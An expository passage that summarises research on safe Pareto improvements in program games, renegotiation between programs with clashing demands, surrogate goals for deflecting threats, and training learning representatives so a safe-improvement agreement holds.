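In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) build safe improvements from programs that read each other, as in program equilibrium. Each program has a default demand. If the defaults clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes outcomes that are better for both sides, and they carry one out if their proposals match. One version leaves each side at least as well off as if it had conceded to the other. For example, if both sides demanded 60%, each would get at least 40%.

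But renegotiation can make higher demands less risky. Without it, an agent facing a demand for 60% gets 40% if it concedes and nothing, or worse, if it also demands 60%. With renegotiation, it gets at least 40% either way, so it has little reason to concede. DiGiovanni expects agents to join a renegotiation scheme only if joining doesn't encourage others to demand more. One possible condition is that each agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins.

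Surrogate goals are another way to make conflict less harmful. Suppose an agent fears threats against its warehouse. It adopts the extra goal of protecting a worthless token, and gives in to threats against the token exactly as often as it would have to threats against the warehouse. If the other side finds it slightly easier to destroy the token, it will threaten the token instead. If the agent then refuses to give in, it loses only the token. According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that first committed to refusing all demands, and then shifted the risk to the token, would have chosen its policy without having much to lose.

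A safe improvement is also safe only relative to a particular default. Oesterheld has pointed out that this leaves the case for using one incomplete, because a player may do better by ordering its representative to dare no matter what than by joining the scheme with the brake. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this problem with improvements that work for any programs the players might otherwise have chosen.

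Learning agents make it harder to keep the representatives' behaviour the same. A representative that learned from the players' actual payoffs would find that they now lose only 2 in a crash, and it would start to dare more often. The players would have to train it with a reward of −10 for each crash instead. If they can do this, they can sign the agreement before they know how their agents will play, and the agents can keep learning while it is in force.
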